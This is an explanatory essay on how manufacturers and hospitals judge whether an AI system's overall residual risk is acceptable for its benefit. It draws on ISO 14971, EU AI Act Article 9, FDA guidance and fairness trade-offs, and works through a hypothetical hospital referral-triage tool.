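# Judging whether a deployed AI system's overall risk is acceptable for its benefit: consistency across groups, reversible errors, human control, limits on change and organisational safeguards

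## What is being judged, and what each factor contributes

Judging the overall risk of an AI system means weighing the good it does in its intended use against all the harm it may still cause after engineers have looked for ways it could hurt someone and added safeguards. Some risk remains because safeguards sometimes fail, and a person with the authority to approve or refuse the system must decide whether the benefit justifies the remaining risk.

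A hypothetical tool sorts 100,000 hospital referrals a year into urgent and routine. It helps patients with serious disease see a specialist sooner when it works, but a patient with early cancer may wait for months if it marks their referral as routine. The manufacturer has to weigh these outcomes before selling the tool, and so does the hospital before switching it on. Five factors affect whether the risk is acceptable for the benefit: how evenly the tool performs across groups of patients, how far people can undo its errors, whether staff really control it, how much it may change after approval, and how well the organisation around it prevents and repairs mistakes.

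### The terms

Makers of medical devices have the most developed rules for this decision. Their vocabulary comes from *Medical devices — Application of risk management to medical devices* (2019), known in the industry as ISO 14971. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, publishes the standard and confirmed the 2019 edition as current in March 2025.

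In that standard, harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the manufacturer has applied safeguards, and overall residual risk is all of a system's residual risks taken together. Benefit means a positive effect on a person's health, patient management or public health.

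The definition of harm is too narrow for some systems. A wrongful arrest seriously harms a person but may not damage health or property, so anyone using the method for policing or public administration first has to widen the definition and write down the new version. The definition of benefit is also narrow. A saving in the hospital's wage bill counts only if it also improves patient care.

The standards define "risk" in two ways. In the final draft of its guidance on machine learning, ISO (2026) notes that its general AI standards define risk as the effect of uncertainties on objectives, which suits business management, while health care still defines it by probability and severity. A supplier who uses the business definition may list a late delivery as a risk alongside a missed cancer. The US standards agency NIST defines risk for AI in general much as health care does, combining an event's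 probability with the magnitude of its consequences, but it allows those consequences to be positive.

### From a single hazard to the overall residual risk

*Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*, by Jos van Vroonhoven, the convener of the standard's working group, divides risk management into six steps: planning, assessing the risks, controlling them, evaluating the overall residual risk, reviewing, and monitoring during production and use.

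The manufacturer states in the plan which risks it will accept and how it will judge them together. ISO requires objective criteria but sets no acceptable levels. The company's top management must set the policy behind these criteria, and that policy must meet any legal requirements. The EU's AI Act, for instance, has its own acceptability test.

Assessment starts from the intended use and foreseeable misuse. For the referral tool, staff might stop reading the letters it marks as routine. The analyst then traces how harm could occur. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here a wrong "routine" label. A hazardous situation arises when someone is exposed to the hazard, as when a patient with an undiagnosed tumour is put in the slow queue. Harm follows if the tumour becomes incurable during the wait. Software often harms people indirectly, by giving wrong information that leads to wrong action.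 The law firm DLA Piper (2024) highlighted this point in the draft of *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF).

The chain from hazard to harm also gives a way to estimate probability. Van Vroonhoven splits the probability of harm, P, into two parts:

P = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that the situation then leads to harm. If one use in 1,000 creates the situation and one situation in 50 ends in injury, P is 1 in 50,000 per use. The same wrong label can also have a milder result, such as extra weeks of pain with no lasting damage, which counts as a separate risk with its own estimate. Analysts who look only at the worst case can miss the larger risk, because milder harms may be far more frequent.

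The manufacturer then chooses controls in a fixed order of preference. It should first try to design the hazard out, for example by keeping referrals for suspected cancer away from the tool altogether. If it can't, it adds a protective measure, such as a screen that withholds a "routine" label until a nurse has confirmed it. Warnings, instructions and training come last. By that ordering, a sentence in the manual telling staff to check every output is among the weakest safeguards, although it is also one of the cheapest. The manufacturer must then verify that each control is in place, works and creates no new risk. The nurse's confirmation, for example, could create a new risk if it delayed urgent referrals. The risk that remains after these controls is the residual risk for that hazard.

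A system can pass at this level, when each hazard is judged separately, and still be too dangerous overall. Suppose a manufacturer accepts any single risk of serious injury below 1 in 10,000 uses, and a device has thirty hazards that each fall just under the limit. Each hazard is acceptable, but together they cause about thirty serious injuries in 10,000 uses, or roughly one in every 330 uses.

That sum works only because the injuries are alike and the hazards independent, whereas real hazards interact. Two hazards may depend on the same safeguard, so that one failure exposes patients to both. Van Vroonhoven gives this as a reason why the overall risk may be unacceptable even when each individual risk is acceptable. The consultancy Oriel STAT describes an insulin pump with several small security weaknesses, each tolerable alone, which together could let an attacker take over the device. *Residual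 Risk*, by the consultancy Maven, cites ISO's general guidance of 2020 that adding up the individual risks numerically will not give the overall residual risk. The risks still have to be combined somehow, and choosing a method is a separate problem.

The 2019 edition also replaced a two-step evaluation of overall residual risk with a single one. Under the 2007 edition, a manufacturer first compared the overall residual risk with its criteria and considered the benefits only if the device failed that comparison. It was unclear whether benefits could already count in the first step. Now the manufacturer weighs the overall residual risk against the benefits of the intended use from the start. If the risk is unacceptable, the manufacturer can add controls, change the design or narrow the intended use, for instance by excluding vulnerable patients, though those patients then lose the benefit too.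 If none of this suffices, the manufacturer must abandon the device.

Before releasing a device that passes, the manufacturer conducts a review to check that it has carried out its plan. It must also tell users about the significant residual risks. This disclosure does not make anyone safer by itself, but it lets a hospital decide whether to use the device. After release, the manufacturer must keep collecting information, because the benefit may turn out smaller than expected or a safer alternative may appear.

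### What machine learning adds

In June 2026 ISO (2026) published a technical specification, ISO/TS 24971-2, on applying this process to medical devices that use machine learning, meaning systems that learn from data. Its introduction, which Certifico's *ISO/TS 24971-2:2026* (2026) reproduces, states that the document adds no new process or requirements. It covers areas where machine learning brings its own risks: data management, feature selection, unwanted bias, information security, and model training and testing. It also distinguishes the performance target that developers set for a model from the criteria for acceptable risk, which the model may fail to meet even if it reaches that target.

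Much of the content comes from a joint guide that the US Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) and the British Standards Institution (BSI) issued in 2023, called TIR34971 in America. AAMI (2023) traced the guide to a 2022 report that the US Food and Drug Administration had recognised, and listed five areas of concern: data management, bias, data storage and privacy, overtrust, and adaptive systems. Pat Baird, co-chair of the AAMI committee, said the risk management process is the same, "but there are new ways to fail".

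BSI's *Application of BS EN ISO 14971 to machine learning in artificial intelligence* (British edition, 2023) describes an image classifier for telling wolves from huskies that had picked up on snow, because the photographs of wolves often had snow in the background. Tests that use similar photographs can miss a fault like this. The fault also repeats wherever the system runs, which is why BSI warned that amplified errors could cause large-scale harm. A fault in the referral tool could affect any of the 100,000 people whose letters pass through it in a year, whereas one doctor's bad habit affects only that doctor's patients.

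The new specification excludes devices that use large language models (the technology behind chatbots) or generative AI, which leaves a large gap. The exclusion was not in the scope that ISO (2025) gave for the first ballot draft in August 2025, but it had appeared by the time the second ballot opened in February 2026. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review of the published text, calls the exclusion "conceptually leaky", because every large language model is also a machine learning model by the specification's own definition. The boundary is even harder to draw for hybrid systems, and NSF's examples include language models whose developers restrict them to acting as classifiers. A referral tool that used a language model to read letters, and could answer only "urgent" or "routine", would be one such system. Its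 manufacturer would have to decide whether the specification applies and defend the decision in the risk file. ISO 14971 would apply either way, because it has no comparable exclusion.

NSF's other main criticism, which matters more for the decision itself, is that the specification identifies hazards but rarely explains how to measure them. It mentions sample sizes for patient populations, the reliability of the people who label the data, and thresholds for detecting a decline in performance, but develops none of them. NSF concedes that this may be appropriate for a technical specification. Still, a manufacturer could cite every clause and have no figure for how often the tool fails or for whom.

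### What each factor changes in the estimate

The five factors act on different parts of the estimate, and official texts name them in different places.

Consistency across groups affects who bears the harm. Two referral tools may miss the same number of cancers a year, one across all patients and the other mostly among patients whose doctors write unusual letters. The second tool exposes that group to a much higher risk than its average suggests. In the final draft of the specification, ISO defines bias as a systematic difference in how a system treats some people, groups or objects compared with others, and counts predictions and decisions as treatment. BSI's 2023 guide also includes health inequity in its scope. In the general standard, ISO observes that people judge a risk differently when it falls on a vulnerable group.

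Reversibility affects severity, particularly through how long a harm lasts. A patient whom the tool wrongly sends to the slow queue for a week loses that week if someone notices the error, but may die if nobody does. The clearest treatment is in a white paper by van Vroonhoven, which BSI published but which does not represent an official BSI position. Its suggested severity levels separate injuries that can leave permanent damage from minor injuries that are transient or reversible. The paper also lists the loss of X-ray images, where retaking them exposes the patient to more radiation. Correcting an error can therefore cause further harm, which the estimate should include.

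Human control changes the chance that an error takes effect. If a nurse corrects a wrong label before the patient joins the queue, the hazardous situation never arises and P1 falls. If a doctor spots the mistake two weeks later, P1 stays the same but P2 may fall. ISO's final draft calls human oversight "critical" for devices that can select and carry out a treatment option with little or no user action. According to NSF, the published version includes a six-level scale of autonomy, from manual support to full autonomy with continuous learning. Neither that description nor a device's place on the scale shows how many errors a hospital's nurses will catch. AAMI's list includes overtrust, which is a reason to measure that number instead of assuming it.

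Limits on change affect how long the evidence stays valid. Every test result describes one version of a model, and the specification recognises that developers may retrain a model at planned intervals or let it learn continuously from each new patient. NSF reports that, where monitoring in use is relevant to safety, manufacturers should now define in their plans what triggers retraining, when to return to an earlier version and how often to check for drift. Greenlight Guru's *Machine Learning, AI and Risk Management* describes the 2023 guide as already including the idea of returning to a validated model. Evidence can also go out of date when the model stays the same, because the data it receives can change. The German technical association VDE uses the term data drift for the loss of accuracy that begins when incoming data no longer resemble the old, for example because image resolution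 has changed.

Organisational safeguards can change every part of the estimate. Paid time for checking raises the share of errors that nurses catch. A procedure for recalling patients makes more errors reversible, and a manager with the authority to switch the tool off can stop a faulty update from spreading. ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer's top management to provide resources, assign competent people, set the policy on acceptable risk and review whether the process still works. ISO's (2020) general guidance on the standard describes commitment at the highest level as essential. The final draft on machine learning adds no specific duties for management, but it calls for a risk team whose members understand machine learning, the clinical workflow and how people use the device.

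Those duties fall on the manufacturer, but much of the protection depends on the hospital. Outside medicine, the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* assigns roles within the organisation that uses AI. Governance officers oversee the AI, and senior leaders set how much risk the organisation will tolerate. Appointing these people reduces risk only when they do something that prevents, detects or repairs an error. Because these safeguards work through the other factors, they are easy to count twice. For example, a hospital that has already counted the nurse's check under human control should not count it again as an organisational safeguard.

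## Set the comparison and the acceptance rule before testing

Before anyone tests the referral tool, the manufacturer and the hospital must decide what to compare it with and which results they would accept. The comparator is what would happen without the AI system, and the acceptance rule is the test that the overall residual risk must pass.

In the running example, 2,000 of the 100,000 patients whom doctors refer each year have urgent disease, with 1,600 in group A and 400 in group B. The groups might differ in age, first language or anything else that could affect how well the tool reads their letters. Staff now sort the letters without AI and miss 20% of the urgent cases in each group, so 320 patients in group A and 80 in group B join the routine queue by mistake. False alarms, meaning routine patients wrongly marked as urgent, are equally common with and without the tool in this example,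 so they can be ignored here. This is rarely true in practice. A developer can usually make a tool catch more urgent cases by letting it raise more false alarms, which then use up specialist appointments.

### Why the rule comes first

A manufacturer that has already seen its results can nearly always find a rule that its product passes. Suppose a tool misses fewer urgent cases in total but more in group B. If nobody fixed the rule before testing, the manufacturer can report the total, and the hospital may never learn that the tool would have failed a different rule. This can happen without dishonesty, because people who have spent years on a product tend to see the favourable comparison as the natural one.

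Choosing the test after seeing the results also makes a lucky pass more likely. Suppose a tool that is no better than present practice has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck. If the manufacturer can choose among five independent tests afterwards, the chance that the tool passes at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Tests on the same data overlap, so the real increase is usually smaller.

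The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official online text of the EU AI Act's risk management rules, requires providers (the companies or bodies that supply AI systems) to test systems the Act classes as high-risk against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined beforehand. If a provider discovers halfway through a test that its rule was badly designed, it should record the change, the reason and who approved it, and then test the system on data that played no part in choosing the new rule.

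A performance target for the model cannot serve as the acceptance rule. Developers might aim for a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that the tool detects 90% of true cases. With 2,000 urgent referrals, it would still miss 200, and the target does not measure how many of those errors a nurse would correct or how many patients would suffer lasting harm. All 200 could be in group B, half of that group's urgent cases. The target can also be too strict. A tool that detects 85% of urgent cases fails it but misses 300 patients, compared with the 400 that staff miss now, so rejecting the tool might leave more people harmed.

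One paragraph of Article 9 requires the thresholds for testing, and a separate paragraph requires that the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk be acceptable.

### Choosing the comparator

An AI system is usually compared with present practice, the best available practice or no service at all. The choice of comparison can change whether the system is judged acceptable, even if its performance stays the same.

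Another hypothetical tool looks for fractures on X-rays taken at night and misses 15 in every 100. The junior doctors on duty miss 20, and a specialist radiologist would miss 10. At a small clinic where nobody reads X-rays until the morning, all 100 go unnoticed overnight. The tool is better than the junior doctors or having nobody read the X-rays overnight, but a hospital that chose it over the radiologist would miss five more fractures in every 100.

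The tool should normally be compared first with present practice, because that is what patients will lose when it arrives. But this comparison lets hospitals whose staff perform badly approve worse tools. Comparing the tool with the best available practice corrects this, provided the hospital could adopt that practice. A hospital should compare the tool with a night radiologist if the tool's price would pay for one, but if no radiologist will work nights at any salary it can pay, the comparison only delays an improvement. Comparing the tool with no service is fair only where no service exists. Suppliers have an interest in describing an understaffed service as a missing one, which could leave patients in poor areas with tools that richer hospitals would refuse.

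The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces the same choice. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* introduces the paper as a request for early feedback. Innolitics, a firm that prepares such devices for FDA review, describes the proposal in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). It reports that when an output has no single correct answer, the agency suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The panel is closer to best available practice, while the median clinician is closer to present practice. Half of all clinicians do at least as well as the median one, so a device that only matches the median could replace a better clinician.

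Whatever comparator the hospital picks, it should compare its whole process for handling referrals now with the whole process it would use with the tool, including the nurse who checks the output. Testing the model alone against a doctor alone would not show how well either process works.

The hospital also has to measure its present practice. Many hospitals would find this hard, because a patient whose cancer was missed may turn up months later at another hospital. If managers instead guess that staff miss 30% of urgent referrals when the true figure is 20%, a tool that misses 25% will appear to reduce the number of missed patients from 600 to 500, when it would actually increase it from 400 to 500.

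### Five possible rules

The rule that seems most demanding requires the manufacturer to reduce risk as far as possible. It stops a company from arguing that a safer design would have cost too much. But a company or hospital could nearly always do more. A nurse could read every letter after the tool, then a second nurse, then a doctor, and each would find a few more errors. The rule sets no limit short of spending the whole budget on reading letters or switching the tool off, and switching it off would also remove the benefit.

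One rule for when to stop reducing risk is that it should be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Under this rule, a company may leave out a safeguard only if the cost is grossly out of proportion to the harm it would prevent, an idea that goes back to *Edwards v National Coal Board*, an English coal-mining case of 1949. To make that comparison, the company has to put a price on harm, and it has an interest in setting the price low because it pays for the safeguards. A tool can also meet this standard while remaining very dangerous if every further safeguard is ruinously expensive, so safety regulators often pair ALARP with an upper limit on risk that applies regardless of cost.

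Under ISO 14971, the manufacturer weighs the overall residual risk against the benefit. This suits medicine, where a treatment with severe side effects can be the right choice for a deadly disease. It works less well when the benefit and the harm fall on different people. Earlier appointments for thousands of patients might outweigh, in this calculation, the deaths of a few whose letters the tool misread. A large benefit can also make harm seem acceptable when the manufacturer could easily have avoided it. A tool that saves fifty lives and causes ten deaths has a clear net benefit, even if a simple repair would have cut the deaths to two. The size of the benefit also depends on the comparator. A mediocre tool has a large benefit compared with no service but may have none compared with present practice.

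Requiring the tool to be no worse than present practice avoids most of this weighing and is easier to test. But no test can show that two error rates are exactly equal, so analysts set a margin, the largest difference they will treat as unimportant. With a margin of two percentage points, a tool that misses 21.9% of urgent referrals instead of 20% could pass if the test were large enough, which would mean 38 more missed patients a year. The hospital should therefore set the margin when it sets the rule. A tool can also pass under this rule while repeating whatever is already wrong with present practice.

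A fixed ceiling, such as one permanent injury in 10,000 referrals, protects each patient however much other people gain. It is also the easiest rule to explain to the public. But somebody has to choose the number and its unit, which matters just as much. That ceiling would allow ten injuries a year at the hospital in the example, and 500 a year if fifty hospitals of the same size bought the tool. It would also reject a tool that caused twelve injuries a year at that hospital, even if present practice caused forty.

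Each rule covers a gap in another, so it makes sense to combine them. A hospital could use a ceiling to exclude intolerable harm, a comparison with present practice to show that the tool is worth having, and ALARP to decide when to stop adding safeguards.

### What European law leaves to the provider

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have required providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* that this requirement was unworkable unless some idea of reasonableness limited it.

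The evidence comes from medical devices. The EU's medical device regulation defines reducing risk "as far as possible" as reducing it "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio", which makes the phrase usable in that regulation. The proposal borrowed the regulation's wording but left out this definition, which suggested that a provider could not count the benefits patients would lose through excessive caution.

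The Commission had already taken a narrow view of the phrase in 2010, when it objected to the European edition of ISO 14971 for treating "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP. The 2012 edition stated that manufacturers in Europe had to reduce all risks "without there being room for economic considerations". The industry group for notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices, reported that the change left it unclear where a manufacturer should stop reducing risk. Companies still considered costs, and some consultants advised clients to keep the economic analysis in a separate document from the risk file.

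Fraser and Bello y Villarino concluded from this history that a rule that sounds stricter can lead to decisions that are less well justified. Every company stops reducing risk at some point. If the law forbids it to mention cost, it will stop for the same reasons but give different ones. A standard of reasonableness would at least make the company show its reasoning, so that a regulator could disagree with it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also argued that regulators and the people affected should have a say in these judgements because they depend on values.

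Reasonableness can give companies a respectable excuse for leaving out expensive safeguards. But the medical device episode suggests that companies also leave them out under the stricter wording, where nobody can inspect those choices.

The final text of Article 9 makes some allowance for cost. Lawmakers replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible". They also limited the whole article to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information. An expensive safeguard would still count as technically feasible if engineers know how to build it. The word "reasonably" allows providers to consider cost, but on a literal reading it only determines which risks the article covers, and providers must still reduce those risks as far as technically feasible.

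Legal scholars have since read the adopted article as a form of ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which a provider must keep reducing risk until the cost of further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. That reading makes the article workable and fits the Act's general commitment to proportionate rules, but the text does not state it. Article 9 has no cost test, and it still lacks the benefit-risk ratio whose absence Fraser and Bello y Villarino criticised. A provider who relies on the ALARP reading should put its cost reasoning in the risk file, where an authority can examine it.

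The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, gave providers of high-risk systems more time to meet their duties under the EU AI Act (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as policing and access to public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

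A European standard is meant to fill in the detail before then. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC put the draft, prEN 18228, out for comment in May 2026. Like ISO 14971, the draft standard *AI Risk Management* (2026) requires objective criteria for acceptable risk and makes management responsible for the policy behind them, but does not specify acceptable levels. It has separate clauses on setting criteria for individual residual risks and for the overall residual risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino had expected standards bodies to shape how companies judge risk from day to day, but the draft leaves the provider to decide how much risk is acceptable.

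The draft goes further than the medical standard by covering risks to fundamental rights, such as wrongful arrest, as well as risks to health and safety.

That raises the disputed question of whether benefits can offset harm to a person's rights, which medical risk management never had to settle. Suppose a face-matching system helps the police find fifty dangerous suspects a year and leads them to arrest two innocent people. A manufacturer used to applying ISO 14971 would weigh the two wrongful arrests against the fifty suspects found.

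Rights law itself gives some support for doing so. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on most rights if the limits have a basis in law and are necessary and proportionate, so the benefit of finding suspects is relevant. But a court applying that test asks whether the police needed to interfere with this person's liberty and whether a gentler method would have worked, rather than simply subtracting this person's loss from everyone else's gains. Some rights, such as the right not to suffer torture, allow no balancing. A software company also has no obvious authority to decide that the benefit justifies two wrongful arrests.

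An annex to the draft standard includes a section on acceptability criteria for interference with fundamental rights, but the annex is informative, meaning it gives guidance rather than requirements. Until the law is clearer, it is safer to treat lawfulness as a separate condition that comes first. A provider should exclude unlawful interference whatever the benefit, and count benefits only when judging the remaining risk.

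### What American agencies ask for

The US budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 also left the acceptable level of risk open, so an agency that gathers the evidence it requires still needs its own rule for making a decision. The memorandum covered "high-impact" AI in federal agencies, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had to test such systems before deploying them and write an impact assessment covering the expected benefit and possible harms. They had a year to comply and then had to stop using any system that fell short, unless a senior official granted a waiver.

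The FDA's discussion paper covers the related question of how much evidence a manufacturer should have to produce. It proposes no change of policy, sets no expectations for future applications and leaves open whether existing law would allow its ideas.

The paper places each function of a device on a grid with two axes. The first axis is how independently the function acts. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), by the American law firm Crowell & Moring, lists four positions on it. Software may give information without directing anyone, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease. It may give information that directs an action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care. It may act under the supervision of a health professional, or entirely on its own. The second axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on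 a wrong output. Functions high on both axes would need the most evidence.

The FDA's examples show why it wants both. Without human involvement, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, because an error with the stroke drug is far more dangerous. Advice alone can also rank high. Innolitics reports that the FDA puts advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid, but advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain or how to adjust an insulin dose near the top.

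The FDA would judge an output by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not make advice less directive. It is also considering whether tools for patients carry more risk, since patients may be less able to notice a mistake, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A tool that sent everyone to the emergency department would count as unsafe, as would one that sent too few people.

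Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971. One axis stands for the probability of harm, since software that acts more independently gets less oversight and its wrong outputs are more likely to cause harm. The other axis stands for severity. The comparison is helpful but loose, because independence affects how likely an error is to reach the patient but not how often the software makes one. An autonomous tool that is almost never wrong may cause less harm than a poor one whose supervisor rarely intervenes. The grid can therefore indicate how closely to examine a device, but it cannot show that the device's risk is acceptable.

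*GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported that the agency had received more than 500 comments by late October and that their advice differed widely. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), written on behalf of members that include device makers, supports the two axes but objects that manufacturers and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on either.

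If the referral tool used a generative model, its classification could depend on how each hospital used it. If the tool displays a priority score and a nurse books the appointment, the manufacturer can call it informational. If the hospital's booking system uses the score to fill the queue automatically, the same software is in effect taking an action. The manufacturer may not know which arrangement each hospital uses.

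The Chamber also fears sharp jumps in what the FDA demands. If a small difference in how a manufacturer describes a device doubled the evidence it needed, companies would design their products to stay just below the threshold. That is a reasonable worry about any grid with a few broad categories, and the Chamber's proposal to raise requirements gradually with risk would help. The Chamber's third objection is that tools for patients should not count as riskier merely because patients use them. An app that collects questions for the next appointment is less dangerous than one that tells a patient to change a dose. But this is compatible with the FDA's concern, because patients who act on the second app's advice may have nobody to check it.

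The FDA also leaves gaps between the grid and an actual decision. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), also from a law firm, notes that the FDA does not describe the evidence it would expect in each region of the grid, or how the regions relate to its existing classes of low-, moderate- and high-risk devices. Lenz makes a more basic objection. Manufacturers derive their acceptance criteria from design inputs, the written requirements for what a product must do, but the FDA offers no method for writing these requirements for software whose outputs vary and whose behaviour may keep changing. Lenz says this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk. Without an answer, a manufacturer could know that it needs a great deal of evidence and still be unsure what the evidence has to show. The question is more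 pressing because the FDA has suggested it might accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors want manufacturers to be responsible for the safety and performance of these devices because manufacturers are best equipped to evaluate them. Manufacturers do have better access to the model and its test data. But they don't know how many urgent referrals a particular hospital misses today, so the hospital has to supply the baseline for comparison, whoever is legally responsible.

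### The rule for the referral tool

The hospital in the example chooses to compare the tool with present practice. It will accept the tool only if using it reduces the total number of patients who suffer permanent harm, without increasing the number in either group.

The rule counts permanent harm rather than missed referrals, because staff can correct some errors in time to prevent it. The hospital therefore has to work out how many of the 400 patients whom staff now miss suffer permanent harm, allowing for the mistakes that staff already catch and correct, and then make the same calculation for the tool.

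Overall, the tool must do better than present practice, because replacing a working system costs money and may cause unforeseen problems. Within each group, it only has to do no worse. A tool that helped group A and left group B unchanged would pass, although some people would object that it widens the gap between them. The rule forbids accepting permanent harm to one group in exchange for an improvement in the other.

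The hospital should record two weaknesses alongside the rule. The rule ignores temporary harm, so a tool could pass while leaving more patients in pain for a month. It also sets no absolute limit on harm, so a tool that did only slightly better than staff do now could pass while still leaving many urgent patients in the wrong queue. The hospital can address the first weakness by tracking delays separately and the second by requiring further safeguards wherever the cost is reasonable.

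Before testing starts, the document should also state what happens if the results are too uncertain to show whether the tool passes. This could easily happen for Group B, which has only 400 urgent cases a year. The hospital decides to count an unclear result as a failure. The manufacturer can then pay for a larger test, and patients are not exposed to the risk while better data is collected.

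## Test whether performance is consistent across groups

The hospital's rule protects group A and group B separately, so one figure for all patients cannot settle whether the referral tool passes. Suppose the tool detects 92.5% of the urgent referrals in group A and 80% of those in group B. Over a year, the results would be:

| | Urgent referrals | Staff miss now | Tool would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
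| Group A | 1,600 | 320 | 120 |
| Group B | 400 | 80 | 80 |
| Both | 2,000 | 400 | 200 |

The tool halves total misses and reaches an overall sensitivity of 90%, but group B does not benefit. An urgent patient's chance of being put in the wrong queue falls from one in five to about one in thirteen in group A and stays at one in five in group B.

Many developers never compare their results across groups. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies and found only 11 that compared accuracy across groups of mothers. Five of the 11 reported significant gaps of more than five percentage points, by body mass index, ethnicity or stage of pregnancy. None of the 78 had set a maximum acceptable gap in advance.

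### Choosing the groups

A hospital could divide its patients in thousands of ways. *meval* (2025), which describes a statistical toolbox for this kind of testing, points out that combining sex, age and type of equipment soon produces groups of a few people each. Testing every group also makes the hospital more likely to reject a good tool if it counts an unclear result as a failure. Suppose a tool is as good as present practice in ten groups and has an 80% chance of proving it in each. If the ten results are independent, the tool passes all of them only about 11% of the time.

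The hospital should therefore pick groups for which it has a plausible reason to expect more errors. Sometimes the reason is biological. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, tested AI for detecting diabetic eye disease. They chose an ethnically diverse population partly because pigment in the retina might affect image quality.

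Differences in performance between types of equipment are easier to overlook. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) describes a brain-scan model that performed about equally well across most groups but differed by scanner manufacturer on two types of scan. Most of the training scans came from Siemens machines. The paper attributes the gaps to the data rather than to a failure of the model, but they still matter to patients whose hospitals use another make of scanner. Clinics with less money may also use cheaper equipment. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI* (2024) reports on an eye-screening system adapted to a low-cost handheld camera, whose pictures have lower contrast and show less of the retina. The developers tested the adapted system in a trial of 626 people rather than assume that the earlier approval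 covered the new camera.

Language matters for any system that reads or listens. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper proposes testing generative devices across dialects, accents and levels of literacy as well as demographic groups. A lack of existing evidence about a group is another reason to test it. The International Centre for Eye Health's *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* describes the first head-to-head comparison of commercial eye-screening systems in an African population, using photographs of 689 people in Tanzania.

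For the referral tool, staff could start by reading a few hundred letters. Letters for patients who need an interpreter may contain shorter histories, and some practices may use a template that the developers never saw. Before seeing any results, the hospital should write down each group and the reason for choosing it.

### Choosing the error that matters

Three measures of consistency are common. Equal sensitivity means the tool detects the same share of true cases in every group. An equal false-alarm rate means it wrongly flags the same share of people without the condition in every group. Equal predictive value means a positive result is equally likely to be correct in every group.

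A tool can rarely meet all three demands at once. Suppose a tool has 90% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate in two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group, 2% have the disease. The tool detects 18 of those 20 people and wrongly flags 98 of the other 980, so a positive result is right 15.5% of the time. In the second group, 10% have the disease. The tool detects 90 of those 100 people and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, so a positive result is right 50% of the time. The tool's error rates are the same in both groups, but a positive result is much less reliable in the first because fewer people there have the disease.

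Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the equation that links these quantities. If p is the prevalence (the share of a group that has the condition), V the predictive value and S the sensitivity, then:

false-alarm rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − V) / V] × S

If the proportion of cases (p) differs between two groups, a positive result can be equally likely to be right (V) in both only if the false-alarm rate or the sensitivity also differs. To make a positive result right half the time in the group where 2% are cases, while still detecting 90% of those cases, the developers would have to cut that group's false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1.8%.

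Chouldechova wanted to explain a public dispute about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The company behind COMPAS replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Both statements were correct, because 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the Florida data reoffended, so equal predictive value meant that the error rates had to differ. If sensitivity were also equal, the false-alarm rate given by the equation would be about 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

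*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a broader version of this result for scores that express a probability. It considered three requirements: a score of 30%, for example, should mean a 30% chance of having the condition in each group; people who have the condition should receive the same average score in each group; and so should people who do not have it. All three can be met only if prediction is perfect or the condition is equally common in both groups. Meeting them approximately requires prediction to be close to perfect or the rates to be close to equal. The proof applies to human judgement as well as software, so a hospital that rejected the tool would still face the same conflict.

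The hospital has to choose which measure to compare across groups, and it should base that choice on which error does the harm. For the referral tool, that error is a missed urgent case, so the hospital compares sensitivity. In police face matching, a false alarm can lead to a wrongful arrest, so the false-alarm rate matters more. The hospital should still report predictive value, because staff who learn that most warnings are wrong may start to ignore them.

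The theorem is also only a limited obstacle to the hospital's rule, because it restricts how similar a tool's results can be across two groups, while the rule compares each group with its own present outcomes. A tool could reduce harm in both groups and still fail two of the three measures.

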